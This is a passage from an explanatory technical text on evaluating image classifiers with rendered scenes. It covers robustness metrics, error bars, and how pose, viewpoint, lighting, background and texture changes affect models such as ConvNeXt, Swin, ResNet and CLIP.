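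They counted a prediction as correct if the right label was among the model's five highest-scoring labels. The objects stand on a dining table, and "dining table" is also an ImageNet category, so a model could recognise the cup and still rank the table first. When the team counted only the first label, the results were too noisy to draw conclusions from. However, when five labels count, the correct label can drop from first place to fifth without changing the score. Removing "dining table" from the permitted answers would have dealt with the table more directly, though not with other objects in the kitchen.

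By this measure, ConvNeXt generally did better with unusual viewpoints and Swin with heavy occlusion, and larger models did better than small ones. To check whether unfamiliarity with renders explained the results, the team also trained all the networks on the rendered objects in the reference pose and repeated the object-rotation test. The conclusions were very similar, which is somewhat reassuring, although a few small ConvNeXt models did very badly when the object faced backwards, possibly because they had overfitted to the reference pose.

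### A worked example

Suppose two models are tested on the same 100 scenes. Model A gets 60 right in the reference version and still gets 45 of those right after the change, so its conserved-prediction rate is 45/60 = 75%. Model B gets 90 right and still gets 63 of those right after the change, a rate of 70%. Model A has the higher rate, but if neither model corrects any of its earlier errors, B is right on 63 scenes after the change and A on only 45.

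That would be acceptable if the rate measured sensitivity to the change and nothing else. It doesn't, because each model has its own set of scenes. Model A's 60 scenes are probably the easy ones. Model B's 90 may include the same 60 plus 30 harder ones, on which its answers were shaky to begin with. Suppose B keeps 51 of the 60 easy scenes and 12 of the 30 harder ones:

| | Right in the reference scene | Still right after the change | Conserved-prediction rate | Rate on the 60 shared scenes |
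|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 45 | 75% | 75% |
| Model B | 90 | 63 | 70% | 85% |

On the scenes that both models recognise at the start, B is clearly more robust. If B had instead kept 42 of the 60 easy scenes and 21 of the 30 harder ones, its total would still be 63, but its rate on the shared scenes would be 70% and A's lead would be real. The two published percentages would be the same in both cases, so a reader could not tell which case was true.

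A fair comparison scores both models only on the scenes that both get right in the reference version, and reports how many such scenes there are. This works well for two models, but with 20, the weakest largely determines which scenes remain, and these may be so easy that changing the pose, lighting, background or occlusion causes few errors.

The flaw probably matters little for the largest models in NVD. With objects at full size, the largest ConvNeXt was right on 93.8% of scenes and the largest Swin on 90.5%, so their two sets must share at least 84.3% of all scenes. When reference scores are lower or further apart, models need to be compared on the common set.

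Taori and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in photographs without discarding any. In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% on a harder test set and another from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate, but it lost 14 points against 5. They plotted accuracy on the harder set against accuracy on the standard one for 78 ordinary classifiers and fitted a trend line. They define a model's effective robustness as

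ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

where acc₁ and acc₂ are its accuracies on the standard and harder sets, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy that the trend predicts for a model with that standard score. A tester with a couple of dozen models could do the same with reference scenes and changed scenes. Models A and B alone would not be enough, since two points can't show what is normal. Taori and colleagues also warn that a modification can raise effective robustness while making the model less accurate on both sets, which would be no improvement at all.

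### Accuracy, conserved predictions and decision margin

Plain accuracy in the changed scenes is the right measure for choosing between A and B for a job, because it doesn't matter then whether the change caused a wrong answer. Conserved predictions are better for finding out what the change did, but they leave out scenes that go from wrong to right. Ruiz and colleagues report in their supplement that adding an occluder sometimes corrected a wrong prediction, and they describe a second measure that counts every prediction that stays the same, right or wrong. It is simplest to publish all four counts: right in both scenes, wrong in both, lost (right to wrong) and gained (wrong to right).

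Both measures treat an answer as simply right or wrong. The decision margin keeps more of the information. If z is the list of raw scores that a classifier gives to the categories, and c is the correct category, the margin is

m = z_c − max z_i, over all i ≠ c

The model is right when the margin m is positive. If a mug scores 9 and its nearest rival, "bucket", scores 6, the margin is 3. If moving the lamp cuts the margin to 1, accuracy and conserved predictions don't change, although the mug is now much closer to being mislabelled. Another mug's margin may fall by only 0.3, from 0.2 to −0.1, and count as a complete failure. Galella and colleagues used the margin in their regressions because its sign shows whether the answer is right, and because raising every score equally doesn't change it.

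Measuring conserved predictions doesn't fully remove the sim-to-real gap, though Ruiz and colleagues hoped it would remove most of it, because models can also start with different margins. Two models may both recognise a rendered cup in the reference scene, one with a margin of 5 and the other with a margin of 0.5 because it handles renders less well. If tilting the cup lowers both margins by 1, only the second model fails, and the tester will wrongly conclude that it is more sensitive to tilt.

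Margins are hard to compare across networks because one network's scores may run from −5 to 20 and another's from −1 to 3. Galella and colleagues therefore rescaled the margins for each model and object to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one across 5,000 renders. A coefficient for camera distance, for example, then shows how much of the model's own variation is associated with distance, but not how much distance harms its performance. A model whose margin barely changes can have the same coefficient as one whose margin drops sharply, so the coefficients need to be read alongside accuracy.

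Many vision-language models output only a text answer, so there is no margin to compute. If the model also provides the probability of each permitted answer, the difference between the logarithms of two of these probabilities can replace the margin.

### Many renders, few objects

NVD has 272,000 images but only 92 objects, so each object appears in almost 3,000 of them. If a model has trouble with a particular hammer, it will probably have trouble with that hammer under most of the 27 lights, so the 27 results are not independent evidence about hammers.

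Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the correction for language-model tests in which several questions concern the same passage of text. Renders of the same object are in the same position. When every object has the same number of renders, his formula for the standard error reduces to approximately

SE = √[ p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (k − 1)r) ]

Here p is the accuracy, n the number of renders, k the number of renders per object, and r the correlation between results for the same object. If r is zero, this is the ordinary formula. If r is one, the test has only as many independent observations as objects.

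At a single camera height, NVD has 2,484 renders (92 objects under 27 lights). At 70% accuracy, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of 0.9 points. If results for renders of the same object have a correlation of 0.5, the true standard error is 3.4 points. Rendering ten times as many lights would leave it at 3.4, while doubling the number of objects would reduce it to 2.4. The 0.5 correlation is only an assumption, but the effect can be large in practice. Miller found that the corrected standard error was three times the ordinary one on one reading test, but only 10% larger on another.

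According to *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017), the correction is appropriate when the groups in the data are a sample from a larger population of groups. A tester therefore needs it to draw conclusions about hammers or pillows in general, but not to describe only these 92 objects. Even with the correction, the error bars will tend to be too narrow, because the 92 objects weren't chosen at random. They were in the ThreeDWorld library and passed the baseline check.

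For the conserved-prediction rate, the bootstrap is easier than a formula because the denominator varies as well as the numerator. The tester draws 92 objects at random from the 92, allowing repeats, takes all the renders of each, and calculates the rate. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the rate depends on which objects are in the set. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, can resample whole groups in this way. Ruiz and colleagues calculated their error bars from 100 bootstrap resamples but do not say whether they resampled objects or single images. If they resampled images, the bars are too short. The error bars on the average coefficients in *MAPS* instead show how much the 20 models differ from one another.

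Comparisons between models can be more precise than these figures suggest if both models are tested on the same renders. A hammer that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, and taking the difference between the two models on each object cancels this shared difficulty. If each model has a standard error of 3.4 points and the correlation between them is 0.5, the difference also has a standard error of 3.4 points, compared with 4.9 if the models were tested on unrelated objects. However, a study with five pairs of models and five scene factors makes 25 such comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about one will look significant by chance. *evalci* can adjust for this across all pairs of models.

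The bootstrap also fails with very few objects. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small tests with known true values and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. For grouped questions, the ordinary, corrected and bootstrap intervals were all too narrow in small tests. Only a Bayesian model that gives each group its own success rate had the right coverage at every size they tried. For renders, such a model would give each object its own success rate and estimate the spread between objects from the data.

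The object counts for single categories in NVD are well inside this range. There are 15 pillows and 10 computer mice, but only three frying pans and one microwave. A simple average over images also gives pillows 15 times the weight of microwaves. If all categories are meant to count equally, the tester can average within each category first. The microwave result will still come from one object, so the tester can't estimate how much results vary between microwaves.

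## Varying pose and viewpoint

The microwave in NVD shows a door and buttons from the front, but from behind it looks like a plain box. People rarely photograph the back of a microwave, so a classifier's training data contains few such views. A renderer can produce that view as easily as any other, so testers can find out which views a model fails on and whether extra training on them helps.

### Turning the object or moving the camera

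Three of the six pose numbers shift the object sideways (x), up or down (y), and towards or away from the camera (z). The other three turn it. Yaw spins it like a cake on a turntable, pitch tips it forwards or backwards, and roll leans it to one side. For each corner point v on the object's surface, the renderer computes a new position

v* = R_yaw R_pitch R_roll v + (x, y, z)

where each R is a 3 × 3 rotation matrix. The rotations apply from right to left, and a different order gives a different pose, so a tester should record the order as well as the angles.

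Turning a mug by 30 degrees gives the same picture as moving the camera 30 degrees around it in the opposite direction, if the background is blank and the lamp is fixed to the camera. In a furnished room, moving the camera also changes the background and the direction the light comes from in the picture.

Ruiz and colleagues tested both turning the object and moving the camera in NVD's kitchen. Many of the lighting environments have a window behind the object, so when the camera moves to the far side, the main light is behind the camera and some scenes are overexposed. On average, ConvNeXt kept more of its correct answers than Swin in both tests, but its lead was smaller when only the object turned, so part of its lead in the moving-camera test probably came from handling the light better. Turning the object is a better test of whether a model recognises a shape from all sides, while moving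 the camera is closer to how a robot's view changes as it drives around a table.

### Ninety million random poses

The best-known pose test dates from 2018 and used networks that are now old. Alcorn and colleagues tested 30 objects, of which 20 were vehicles and most of the rest were things found in the street. They chose all six pose parameters at random and rendered a million poses of each object at each of three light levels, for a total of 90 million images. For the median object, Inception-v3 labelled 3.09% of the renders correctly.

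Individual objects vary widely around the median, from 0.29% for the jeep to 49.88% for the umbrella, with the school bus at 3.48% and the street sign at 26.32%. The mean is 7.1%. All eight objects below 1% are vehicles, including a minivan, a minibus, a beach wagon and a police van. ImageNet has a separate label for each of these, so some of the errors may be confusions between similar vehicles.

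Correct answers clustered at a few angles and at short distances, while confident errors were spread almost evenly over the range of poses. The network's confidence was usually lower when it was wrong, with a median of 0.21 against 0.41 when it was right. The team also compared some of the failed poses with all of the roughly 1,300 ImageNet training photographs of the same category and found no similar views, which suggests that the network had never trained on such poses.

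### Why 3% is not an everyday accuracy

A classifier's accuracy depends on which poses it meets:

accuracy = ∫ a(w) p(w) dw

Here a(w) is the accuracy at pose w, and p(w) is how often that pose occurs. Alcorn and colleagues made p(w) uniform, so an upside-down bus counted as much as an upright one. They drew the depth evenly from a long range, so the object is tiny in many images. Only the object's centre had to be inside the frame, so an object near the edge could be half cut off. Drawing the three angles evenly also did not cover the orientations evenly, just as drawing latitudes and longitudes evenly puts too many points near the poles of a globe.

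Inception-v3 scored 83% on ordinary views of the same objects. If 95% of an application's pictures were ordinary views and 5% were like the random ones, the model's accuracy would be about 79%.

The error rate also depends heavily on the range of viewpoints sampled. In *ViewFool*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) drew random viewpoints from a narrower range, chosen so that people could still recognise the objects. ResNet-50 misclassified 54% of those renders, compared with the 97% that Inception-v3 typically misclassified over the wider range. The objects and networks also differed, but the narrower range probably explains most of the gap.

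Some views are also ambiguous for anyone. A painting seen exactly edge-on is a thin line. Vision researchers call this an accidental viewpoint, because the camera happens to line up with the object in a way that hides its shape. To separate such views from merely unfamiliar ones, Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, used the fact that a small camera movement changes an accidental view a lot. A vision model turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and they scored each viewpoint v by

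S(v) = average of d(f(v), f(u)) over nearby viewpoints u

where f gives the features and d is the distance between two sets of them. They called the 3% of views with the highest scores unstable and had a clustering program split these into two groups. On inspection, one group consisted largely of accidental views and the other of unfamiliar ones.

On renders of household products, CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, had the correct category among its five best matches for 68.74% of stable views, 42.56% of unfamiliar views and 3.00% of accidental views. The split between these types is imperfect, since CLIP's sorting of the views agreed with a human annotator's on only 69% of 2,000 views. Still, nine vision models agreed moderately about which views were accidental and hardly at all about which were unfamiliar. This is expected if accidental views depend on geometry and unfamiliar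 ones depend on each model's training.

However, a simple classifier trained on CLIP's features labelled 63% of accidental views correctly. In a catalogue of household products, a thin vertical line is probably a painting, and a classifier can learn that without recovering any shape.

Ambiguous, tiny and cropped views can't explain all of the failures in the 2018 test. Alcorn and colleagues ran the same random procedure on three soccer balls and found error rates of only 4%, 4% and 5%. A ball looks much the same from every side, so the random angles barely changed its appearance, although its distance and position varied as before. A soccer ball's bold pattern may be easier to recognize at a small size than a jeep is. A volleyball and a ping-pong ball had error rates of 47% and 48%, though the wrong answers were often sensible, such as "golf ball". Even so, the results suggest that much of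 the trouble with vehicles came from the angle.

### A tilt of 8 degrees

To see which of the six numbers mattered most, Alcorn and colleagues took, for each object, 100 poses that the network had labelled correctly. They then gave one number 100 new random values while holding the other five fixed. The table gives medians across objects.

| Number changed | New values that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
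|---|---|---|
| Sideways position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Height in the frame | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the image |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |

The 8.02 degrees is the smallest pitch change that caused an error for a typical object in a typical starting pose. The test could not measure very small changes well, because the nearest of 100 random angles is on average about 1.8 degrees from the starting pose.

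The starting poses also make the network look more fragile than it would be in ordinary use. They came from the random test, where correct answers were rare and confined to small regions, so many were probably close to poses the network gets wrong. An upright bus seen from the front may tolerate a much larger tilt. A test of fragility in ordinary use would start from reference scenes and increase the angle in small steps.

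### Searching for a chosen wrong label

Alcorn and colleagues also tried to make the network give a particular wrong answer. For each object they chose the 50 wrong labels that had come up most often and made 50 attempts at each. In each attempt, they tried random poses at 30 depths and started the search from the pose that gave the chosen label the highest probability. They then ran the search for 100 steps, using one of three methods.

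Random search repeatedly sampled new poses, with the depth limited to the range between the two most promising values. It produced the chosen label in 78% of attempts.

The finite-difference method estimated a slope for each pose number w by rendering the object on either side of its current value:

slope ≈ [ℓ(w + h/2) − ℓ(w − h/2)] / h, with h = 0.001

The loss ℓ falls as the chosen label becomes more probable, so the search moved each number in the direction that lowers ℓ. The team stored every angle as a sine and a cosine so that 359 degrees and 0 degrees would have similar values. This gave nine numbers to adjust and required 18 renders per step. The method succeeded in 92% of attempts, but it used about 1,800 renders, compared with about 100 for random search. Its 14-point advantage therefore doesn't show that it is better with the same number of renders.

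The third method took its slopes from a differentiable renderer and succeeded in only 32% of attempts. The paper warns that this figure is not directly comparable with the other two, because the team had to match the lighting by eye and prepare the 3D models differently. The renderer's slopes were also approximate and noisy. The result is a reason to check a differentiable renderer against finite differences before relying on it, but it is weak evidence about how current ones such as Mitsuba 3 would perform.

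### Do other networks fail on the same poses?

The team tested AlexNet and ResNet-50 on the poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with a confidence of at least 0.9. AlexNet mislabelled a median of 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 99.4%. But AlexNet also mislabelled 99.67% of randomly chosen poses of the same objects, so its error rate on the selected poses is not strong evidence that it shares specific weaknesses with Inception-v3.

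The comparison with YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different set of photographs, is more useful because it has a proper baseline. On 13 objects that YOLOv3 recognised well in ordinary views, it failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong and about 19% of those that Inception-v3 got right. Poses that are hard for one network therefore tend to be hard for the other. The overlap varied by object. Among the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong, YOLOv3 still detected the umbrella in 67% but the school bus in only 0.3%.

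### Camera height and visible parts

When the camera in NVD moved from its 45-degree reference view towards table level or directly overhead, every network gave fewer correct answers. The best one, the largest ConvNeXt with extra training on a bigger version of ImageNet, kept about 73% of its correct answers when the camera pointed straight down. Networks with more training data kept more of their correct answers. ConvNeXt did better than Swin from above at every size, but the Small ConvNeXt did very badly near table level, a weakness that a single score for "viewpoint robustness" would have hidden.

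Some of the loss in accuracy for overhead views is probably unavoidable. A cup seen from directly above is little more than a circle, whereas a plate may be easier to recognise from there than from the side. Results for each category would help separate the two cases.

Leclerc and colleagues looked instead at which parts of the object were in view. Along with each render, 3DB can save a map that links every pixel of the object to a point on its surface. For each surface point s, the team calculated

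A(s) = correct renders in which s is visible / all renders in which s is visible

and coloured the 3D model accordingly. This heatmap shows at a glance which sides of an object go with errors. For the mug, accuracy was high when the bottom rim was visible and low when the interior was.

The heatmap alone can't show that the interior caused the errors, because less of the mug's side is visible from viewpoints high enough to show the interior, and the interior is always hidden when the bottom rim is visible. The experiment with water, milk and coffee was needed next because it changed the mug's contents but not the viewpoint.

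### ViewFool and regions of bad viewpoints

One bad viewpoint is not much use to someone holding a real camera, who will never hit the exact angle. It may also depend on a flaw in one particular render. *ViewFool* therefore searches for a whole region of bad viewpoints around each object. Its six numbers describe the camera, three for its rotation and three for its position, and the search looks for a probability distribution p over them that maximises

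average loss over viewpoints drawn from p + λ H(p)

The loss is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. H(p) is the entropy of the distribution, which measures how spread out it is, and λ sets the weight of this term. Without the entropy term, the optimal distribution would put all its probability on the single viewpoint with the highest loss.

Dong and colleagues described the distribution by a centre and a width for each of the six numbers. At every step, the program samples 50 viewpoints, renders them and records the loss for each. It then shifts the centre towards the viewpoints with high losses and adjusts the widths. The 100 steps use 5,000 renders per object. The renders come from a NeRF, which is differentiable, but computing the derivatives for a whole image would have taken more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory.

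With λ = 0.01, ResNet-50 misclassified 88.8% of renders drawn from the final distributions for 100 objects, compared with 92.0% with λ = 0, but the typical spread in the horizontal angle was 21.6 degrees instead of 4.6. Viewpoints at the centres of the wider distributions also caused more errors on images of the original 3D models. The classifier failed on 98% of the NeRF renders and 91% of the matching images of the original models, compared with 96% and 87% for the narrower distributions.

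The team then filmed eight real objects with a phone from near the viewpoints the search had found. ResNet-50 misclassified seven of them in 81% to 100% of the video frames. It never misclassified the eighth, an orange, which, like the soccer balls, looks much the same from every side.

The ImageNet-V benchmark contains 10,000 images on a white background, made by drawing 100 viewpoints from the distribution for each object. Most of the 40 classifiers tested scored 70–80% on ordinary views of the same objects, but none reached 50% on ImageNet-V. Because the search had targeted ResNet-50, these scores measure accuracy on viewpoints that are bad for ResNet-50, and other models' worst viewpoints may differ.

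A distribution with one centre can also miss viewpoints that cause errors on the opposite side of the object. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, used a mixture of several distributions with different centres. They used this method to build ImageNet-V+, which has about 100,000 images of 1,000 objects. The best of 40 existing classifiers scored 29.37% on it.

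Models trained on images and text from the web have since done much better. *Omniview-Tuning* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest version of MetaCLIP, a CLIP-type model, scored 77.3% on ImageNet-V and 66.4% on ImageNet-V+ without special training on viewpoints.

*PROGRESSLM* (2026) tested vision-language models on a harder problem, judging how far a task has progressed by comparing an image with a visual demonstration. Most models did substantially worse when the image and demonstration came from different camera positions, and the drop was especially large for small and medium-sized models. Prompting models to reason about progress helped weaker ones little. Strong ones such as GPT-5 improved modestly when the viewpoints differed, but often became less accurate when the viewpoints matched. The task requires matching two scenes, so the results don't show that these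 models would fail to name a single object from an unusual angle.

### Training on failed poses

Alcorn and colleagues tried to fix these failures by training AlexNet on 1,300 failed poses of each of their 30 objects alongside the ordinary ImageNet photographs. Its median error on new random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same categories, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%.

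The set-up made it easy for the network to memorise the objects. Each category had a single 3D model, so the network could distinguish the 30 objects by colour or some other detail without learning what their categories look like from odd angles. The team also put the failed poses into 30 extra categories and accepted either the original or the new label as correct. They point out that the plain grey background may have been enough to separate these images from the photographs. The experiment shows that training on a single model of a jeep doesn't teach a network what jeeps in general look like from odd angles, though training on many different models might.

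The 2023 work behind ImageNet-V+ used more objects and a method called viewpoint-invariant adversarial training, or VIAT. VIAT alternates between searching for viewpoints that raise the classifier's loss and training the classifier to lower its loss on renders from those viewpoints. To save time, each round runs a new search for only one object per category. Training can also reuse one object's difficult viewpoints for others in the same category, because different sofas, for example, tend to be hard to recognise from the same angles.

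Ruan and colleagues had ten objects in each of 100 categories and kept one object per category for testing. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy after different kinds of training.

| Training images | Bad viewpoints of the held-out objects | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 8.98% | 85.60% |
| Photographs and renders from ordinary viewpoints | 19.30% | 85.76% |
| Photographs and renders from random viewpoints | 33.52% | 85.82% |
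| Photographs and renders from searched viewpoints (VIAT) | 59.61% | 85.70% |

The transformer ViT-B/16 improved from 29.10% to 83.13% with VIAT. The benefit of training on bad viewpoints can extend to new objects, at least when each category has nine training objects instead of one. The second row shows that about 10 points of ResNet-50's gain came from training on ordinary views of the renders, probably because the model adapted to how they look.

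The gains were much smaller on images from other sources. ResNet-50 rose from 28.15% to 38.96% on ImageNet-V, whose objects came from a different collection, and from 57.41% to 65.86% on MIRO, a set of photographs of objects from all around. On ObjectNet, it rose only from 35.92% to 37.39%. ObjectNet images vary in much more than viewpoint, so fixing every viewpoint error would still have left other errors, but a gain of 1.5 points is far below the 50-point gain on the team's own renders. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) added a way to certify a radius around a viewpoint, a range of camera movement within which the prediction provably stays the same.

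Training ResNet-50 with VIAT on 1,000 objects takes about 400 hours of graphics-processor time. *Omniview-Tuning* avoids the repeated search and works on models like CLIP. Its dataset contains 4.6 million images of more than 100,000 objects, some rendered from 100 random viewpoints and others taken from videos of real objects. Another AI model wrote the captions, but it too misnamed objects seen from odd angles, so the researchers included the correct category in its instructions.

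During training, the program averages the features of all the views of an object, giving more weight to views that resemble others. It then picks the five views furthest from that average and pulls their features towards it. Leaving the other views alone reduces the risk of damaging what the model has already learned. Training also changes only the parameters added to the model. The smallest model has 151 million original parameters and 6.6 million added ones.

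Ruan and colleagues report average gains of 8.9 to 10.2 points on four viewpoint benchmarks for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Some of the training images appear to show the same 1,000 objects as one of the benchmarks, ImageNet-V+, so the last column of the table gives the average gain without it.

| Model | Gain on all four benchmarks | Gain without ImageNet-V+ |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, small | 9.6 | 5.3 |
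| OpenCLIP, medium | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| OpenCLIP, large | 8.9 | 6.4 |
| MetaCLIP, small | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| MetaCLIP, medium | 6.9 | 4.2 |
| MetaCLIP, large | 1.8 | −0.5 |

The method still helps five of the six models, but not the large MetaCLIP, which was the best to begin with. It also lowers scores on other datasets. The small OpenCLIP lost about 11 points on both CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs, and ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. The large OpenCLIP lost 4.5 and 3.2 points, respectively.

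The same team put the retrained image encoder into LLaVA, a vision-language model that describes pictures in words. By their strictest measure, the larger version of LLaVA named the object correctly in 26.4% of ImageNet-V+ renders, up from 21.2%. On photographs of objects in unusual poses, the figure fell from 48.6% to 48.2%.

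## Varying light, texture and background

A tester can also keep the object in place and change the light, the object's texture or the background. Each is a single entry in the scene description, but changing one often changes other things in the image too, so much of the work in these tests is isolating the effect of each change.

### What else changes in the image

Lighting involves several factors. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a robustness test for robot policies in simulation, sets four of them separately in the scene file: the colour of the light, its direction, the strength of highlights on shiny surfaces, and whether the robot arm and objects cast shadows. Moving a lamp to one side of a mug darkens half of the mug, casts a shadow across the table and shifts the highlight on the glaze. If a model then fails, any of these changes could be the cause.

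If a tester keeps halving the lamp's power in a renderer with a fixed exposure, the images soon become nearly black, and few real cameras would take such pictures. A phone camera makes up for a dim room with a longer exposure, so the photograph is noisier but not much darker.

A texture is an image wrapped around the object's surface. Replacing it keeps the shape the same but changes the object's average colour and brightness and the number of edges inside its outline. Zebra stripes can make a mug's handle hard to trace, even for a model never trained on zebras. A plain grey mug is a useful control. If the model fails on the grey mug as well, it probably relied on the original texture. If it recognises the grey mug but labels the striped one "zebra", it based that label on the stripes.

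A new background changes the amount of clutter and the contrast along the object's outline. If the background is an HDRI environment, it also changes the light.

### Separating an environment's light from its background

Blender has a "transparent film" setting that lets an HDRI environment light the object without appearing behind it. The render stores an opacity α for each pixel, and the tester adds a background afterwards:

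I = αF + (1 − α)B

Here F is the colour of the rendered object, B is the colour of the new background and I is the final pixel. In *Frozen Scenes, Shifting Winners*, Lam, Li and Lyu (2026) used this method to change backgrounds while keeping the light the same.

With two environments, a tester can make four versions of every scene. Suppose a classifier's accuracy on a set of mugs is as follows (the numbers are invented):

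| | Kitchen background | Garden background |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen light | 80% | 60% |
| Garden light | 72% | 50% |

Swapping the whole environment lowers accuracy from 80% to 50%. Changing only the background lowers it by 20 points under kitchen light and 22 under garden light, an average of 21. Changing only the light lowers it by 8 points against the kitchen background and 10 against the garden, an average of 9. These two averages always add up to the full drop, here 30 points. An ordinary HDRI swap would give only the 80% and 50% figures, which aren't enough to divide the drop between background and light.

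The method works best for matt objects, because a steel kettle lit by the kitchen still reflects the kitchen when the tester pastes it into the garden. A pasted mug also casts no shadow and may be lit from the wrong side. The tester should at least composite all four versions in the same way, so that missing shadows affect all of them rather than only two.

Another option is to build the surroundings from 3D objects and change only the light. Ruiz and colleagues did this in NVD, whose 27 HDRI environments range from dim to overexposed and differ in colour and direction. They averaged their results over these lights, so their curves don't show which lights reduced performance. Galella and colleagues' tool, *MAPS*, avoids the problem by using a separate lamp and a plain coloured background.

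NVD's two rotation tests also help separate the effects of light and pose. Both show the back of a microwave, but the direction of the window light in the picture changes only when the camera moves. ConvNeXt's lead over Swin is larger in the moving-camera test, which suggests that ConvNeXt is more robust to changes in light.

The separation is only partial, because moving the camera also brings a different part of the kitchen into view. ConvNeXt may have done better because of that background rather than the light. A tester who used a movable lamp instead of a window could add a third run in which the lamp turns with the object. That would reproduce the lighting of the moving-camera test while keeping the background unchanged.

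### How much light matters

Alcorn and colleagues repeated their random-pose test of Inception-v3 under bright, medium and dark white light from directly above. For each of the 30 objects, they took the largest difference in accuracy between any two settings. The median of these differences was 2.29 percentage points.

That should be judged against the median accuracy across all three settings, which was only 3.09%. A difference in accuracy can't exceed the higher of the two accuracies, so near zero even a severe effect looks minor. For example, if a network recognises an object in 4% of poses in bright light and 1% in the dark, the difference is only 3 points, but dimming the light has removed three-quarters of the correct answers. With a million renders per setting, the standard error is about 0.02 points, so chance has little effect on the comparison.

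The team concluded more narrowly that poses cause failures under all three lights, which the data support. They also listed the 50 most frequent labels for each object under each light. For the median object, only 47.1% of the labels across the three lists appeared on all three, so the light did affect which labels the network gave. A better test of sensitivity to light would start from the ordinary views, where the network scored 83%, and would also vary the light's direction and colour.

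*PUG* measured the accuracy of 11 models, all from 2023 or earlier, on its ImageNet set, which varies only one factor at a time. The table gives accuracy in percent for seven of the models and the range for all 11.

| Model | ImageNet photographs | Camera yaw | Size | Texture | Background | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 38.1 | 35.7 | 27.0 | 29.5 | 13.6 |
| Swin | 83.6 | 56.0 | 52.9 | 40.1 | 42.0 | 19.1 |
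| ViT-Base | 84.3 | 37.5 | 33.0 | 28.5 | 26.6 | 4.1 |
| ViT-Large | 85.8 | 52.2 | 46.4 | 42.9 | 34.6 | 8.9 |
| BiT | 80.3 | 40.5 | 37.3 | 23.4 | 20.5 | 6.3 |
| DINOv2 | 84.5 | 45.6 | 43.1 | 35.0 | 30.9 | 6.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8 | 52.3 | 50.6 | 41.1 | 33.0 | 4.3 |
| All 11 | 62.9–85.8 | 31.7–56.0 | 30.5–52.9 | 23.4–42.9 | 20.5–42.0 | 3.3–19.1 |

Every model did worst when the light varied, but the table doesn't show that light is generally the hardest factor. Each figure is an average over the chosen settings, and the table doesn't include accuracy on the reference scene, which is needed to calculate a drop. The light figure combines seven intensities, and a few very dark or overexposed ones could account for much of the low accuracy. With a milder set of intensities, the models might have done better on light than on texture.

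The comparison between models is more reliable, because they all received the same images. ViT-Base is slightly more accurate than Swin on photographs but less accurate on every rendered factor, with a gap of 15 points for light. Across the 11 models, the team found no significant relationship between accuracy on ImageNet photographs and accuracy on the renders.

Lam and colleagues provide newer evidence from the automatic grading of text-to-3D systems, which build a 3D room from a written description. A common way to grade such a system is to render the room and have a model like CLIP score how well the picture matches the description. Lam and colleagues took 300 finished rooms and changed only the rendering and the caption's wording. For each room, they divided the difference between its highest and lowest scores by its average score.

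Among 12 CLIP-type scorers, changing the light moved the score by 10% to 19% of its average, and changing the background moved it by 5% to 12%. For SigLIP 2, a more recent model of a similar kind, the figures were 23% and 14%. All 19 scorers of text–image match were more sensitive to light than to background. However, the backgrounds were only plain colours, and in 13% of the rooms changing the colour left the image unchanged because the default view was from directly above and showed no background. Real surroundings would probably have had a larger effect.

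The brightest of the eight lighting environments was nearly 40 times as bright as the darkest. Scores tended to be higher in brighter environments, with a correlation of 0.84, but the environments also differed in colour and direction, so brightness may not be the only cause. The darkest environment, a studio, lowered scores less than a somewhat brighter night scene.

A lower score in the dark may be reasonable, since people also see less of a dark room. A change of light matters more if it reverses which of two systems scores higher. With one CLIP model as the scorer, the system Scenethesis beat another, I-Design, by 0.91 points under city light and lost by the same amount under night light. But no reversal, including this one, remained statistically significant after the team accounted for the more than 110,000 comparisons they had searched.

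Photographs are not much help for checking lighting results. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) describes ImageNet-ES, which was made by photographing pictures on a monitor with the room lights on or off and with varied camera settings. The content of each picture stays the same, but the room light falls on the screen and not on the pictured object, so the object's shading and shadows never change. A renderer recalculates them for every new light.

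### Animal skins on household objects

In the best-known rendered test of texture, from 2021, Leclerc and colleagues wrapped seven animal skins, including leopard, zebra and crocodile, around eight 3D objects such as a mug and a teapot. They tested a ResNet-18 on the images. They were repeating an experiment in which Geirhos and others merged the texture of one photograph with the shapes in another. People usually named the shape in the merged photographs, while convolutional networks usually named the texture. Those photographs look unnatural, but the rendered objects, such as a leopard-print teapot, could exist.

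On images that the ResNet-18 had classified correctly with the original texture, each new skin cut accuracy by about the same amount, 90–95%. This drop shows that the model depended on the original surface, but any strange pattern might have had the same effect. The wrong labels usually matched the skin better than the object. Together, the drop and the wrong labels show that the model used texture as a shortcut. For example, leopard spots predict the label "leopard" in photographs, but a teapot can have them too.

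The pitcher was an exception, as the model most often labelled it "vase". Leclerc and colleagues looked through the training photographs and suggest that vases vary so much in texture that the model had to learn their shape. If so, training on more varied textures might also reduce the model's reliance on texture for other objects, but the team didn't test this.

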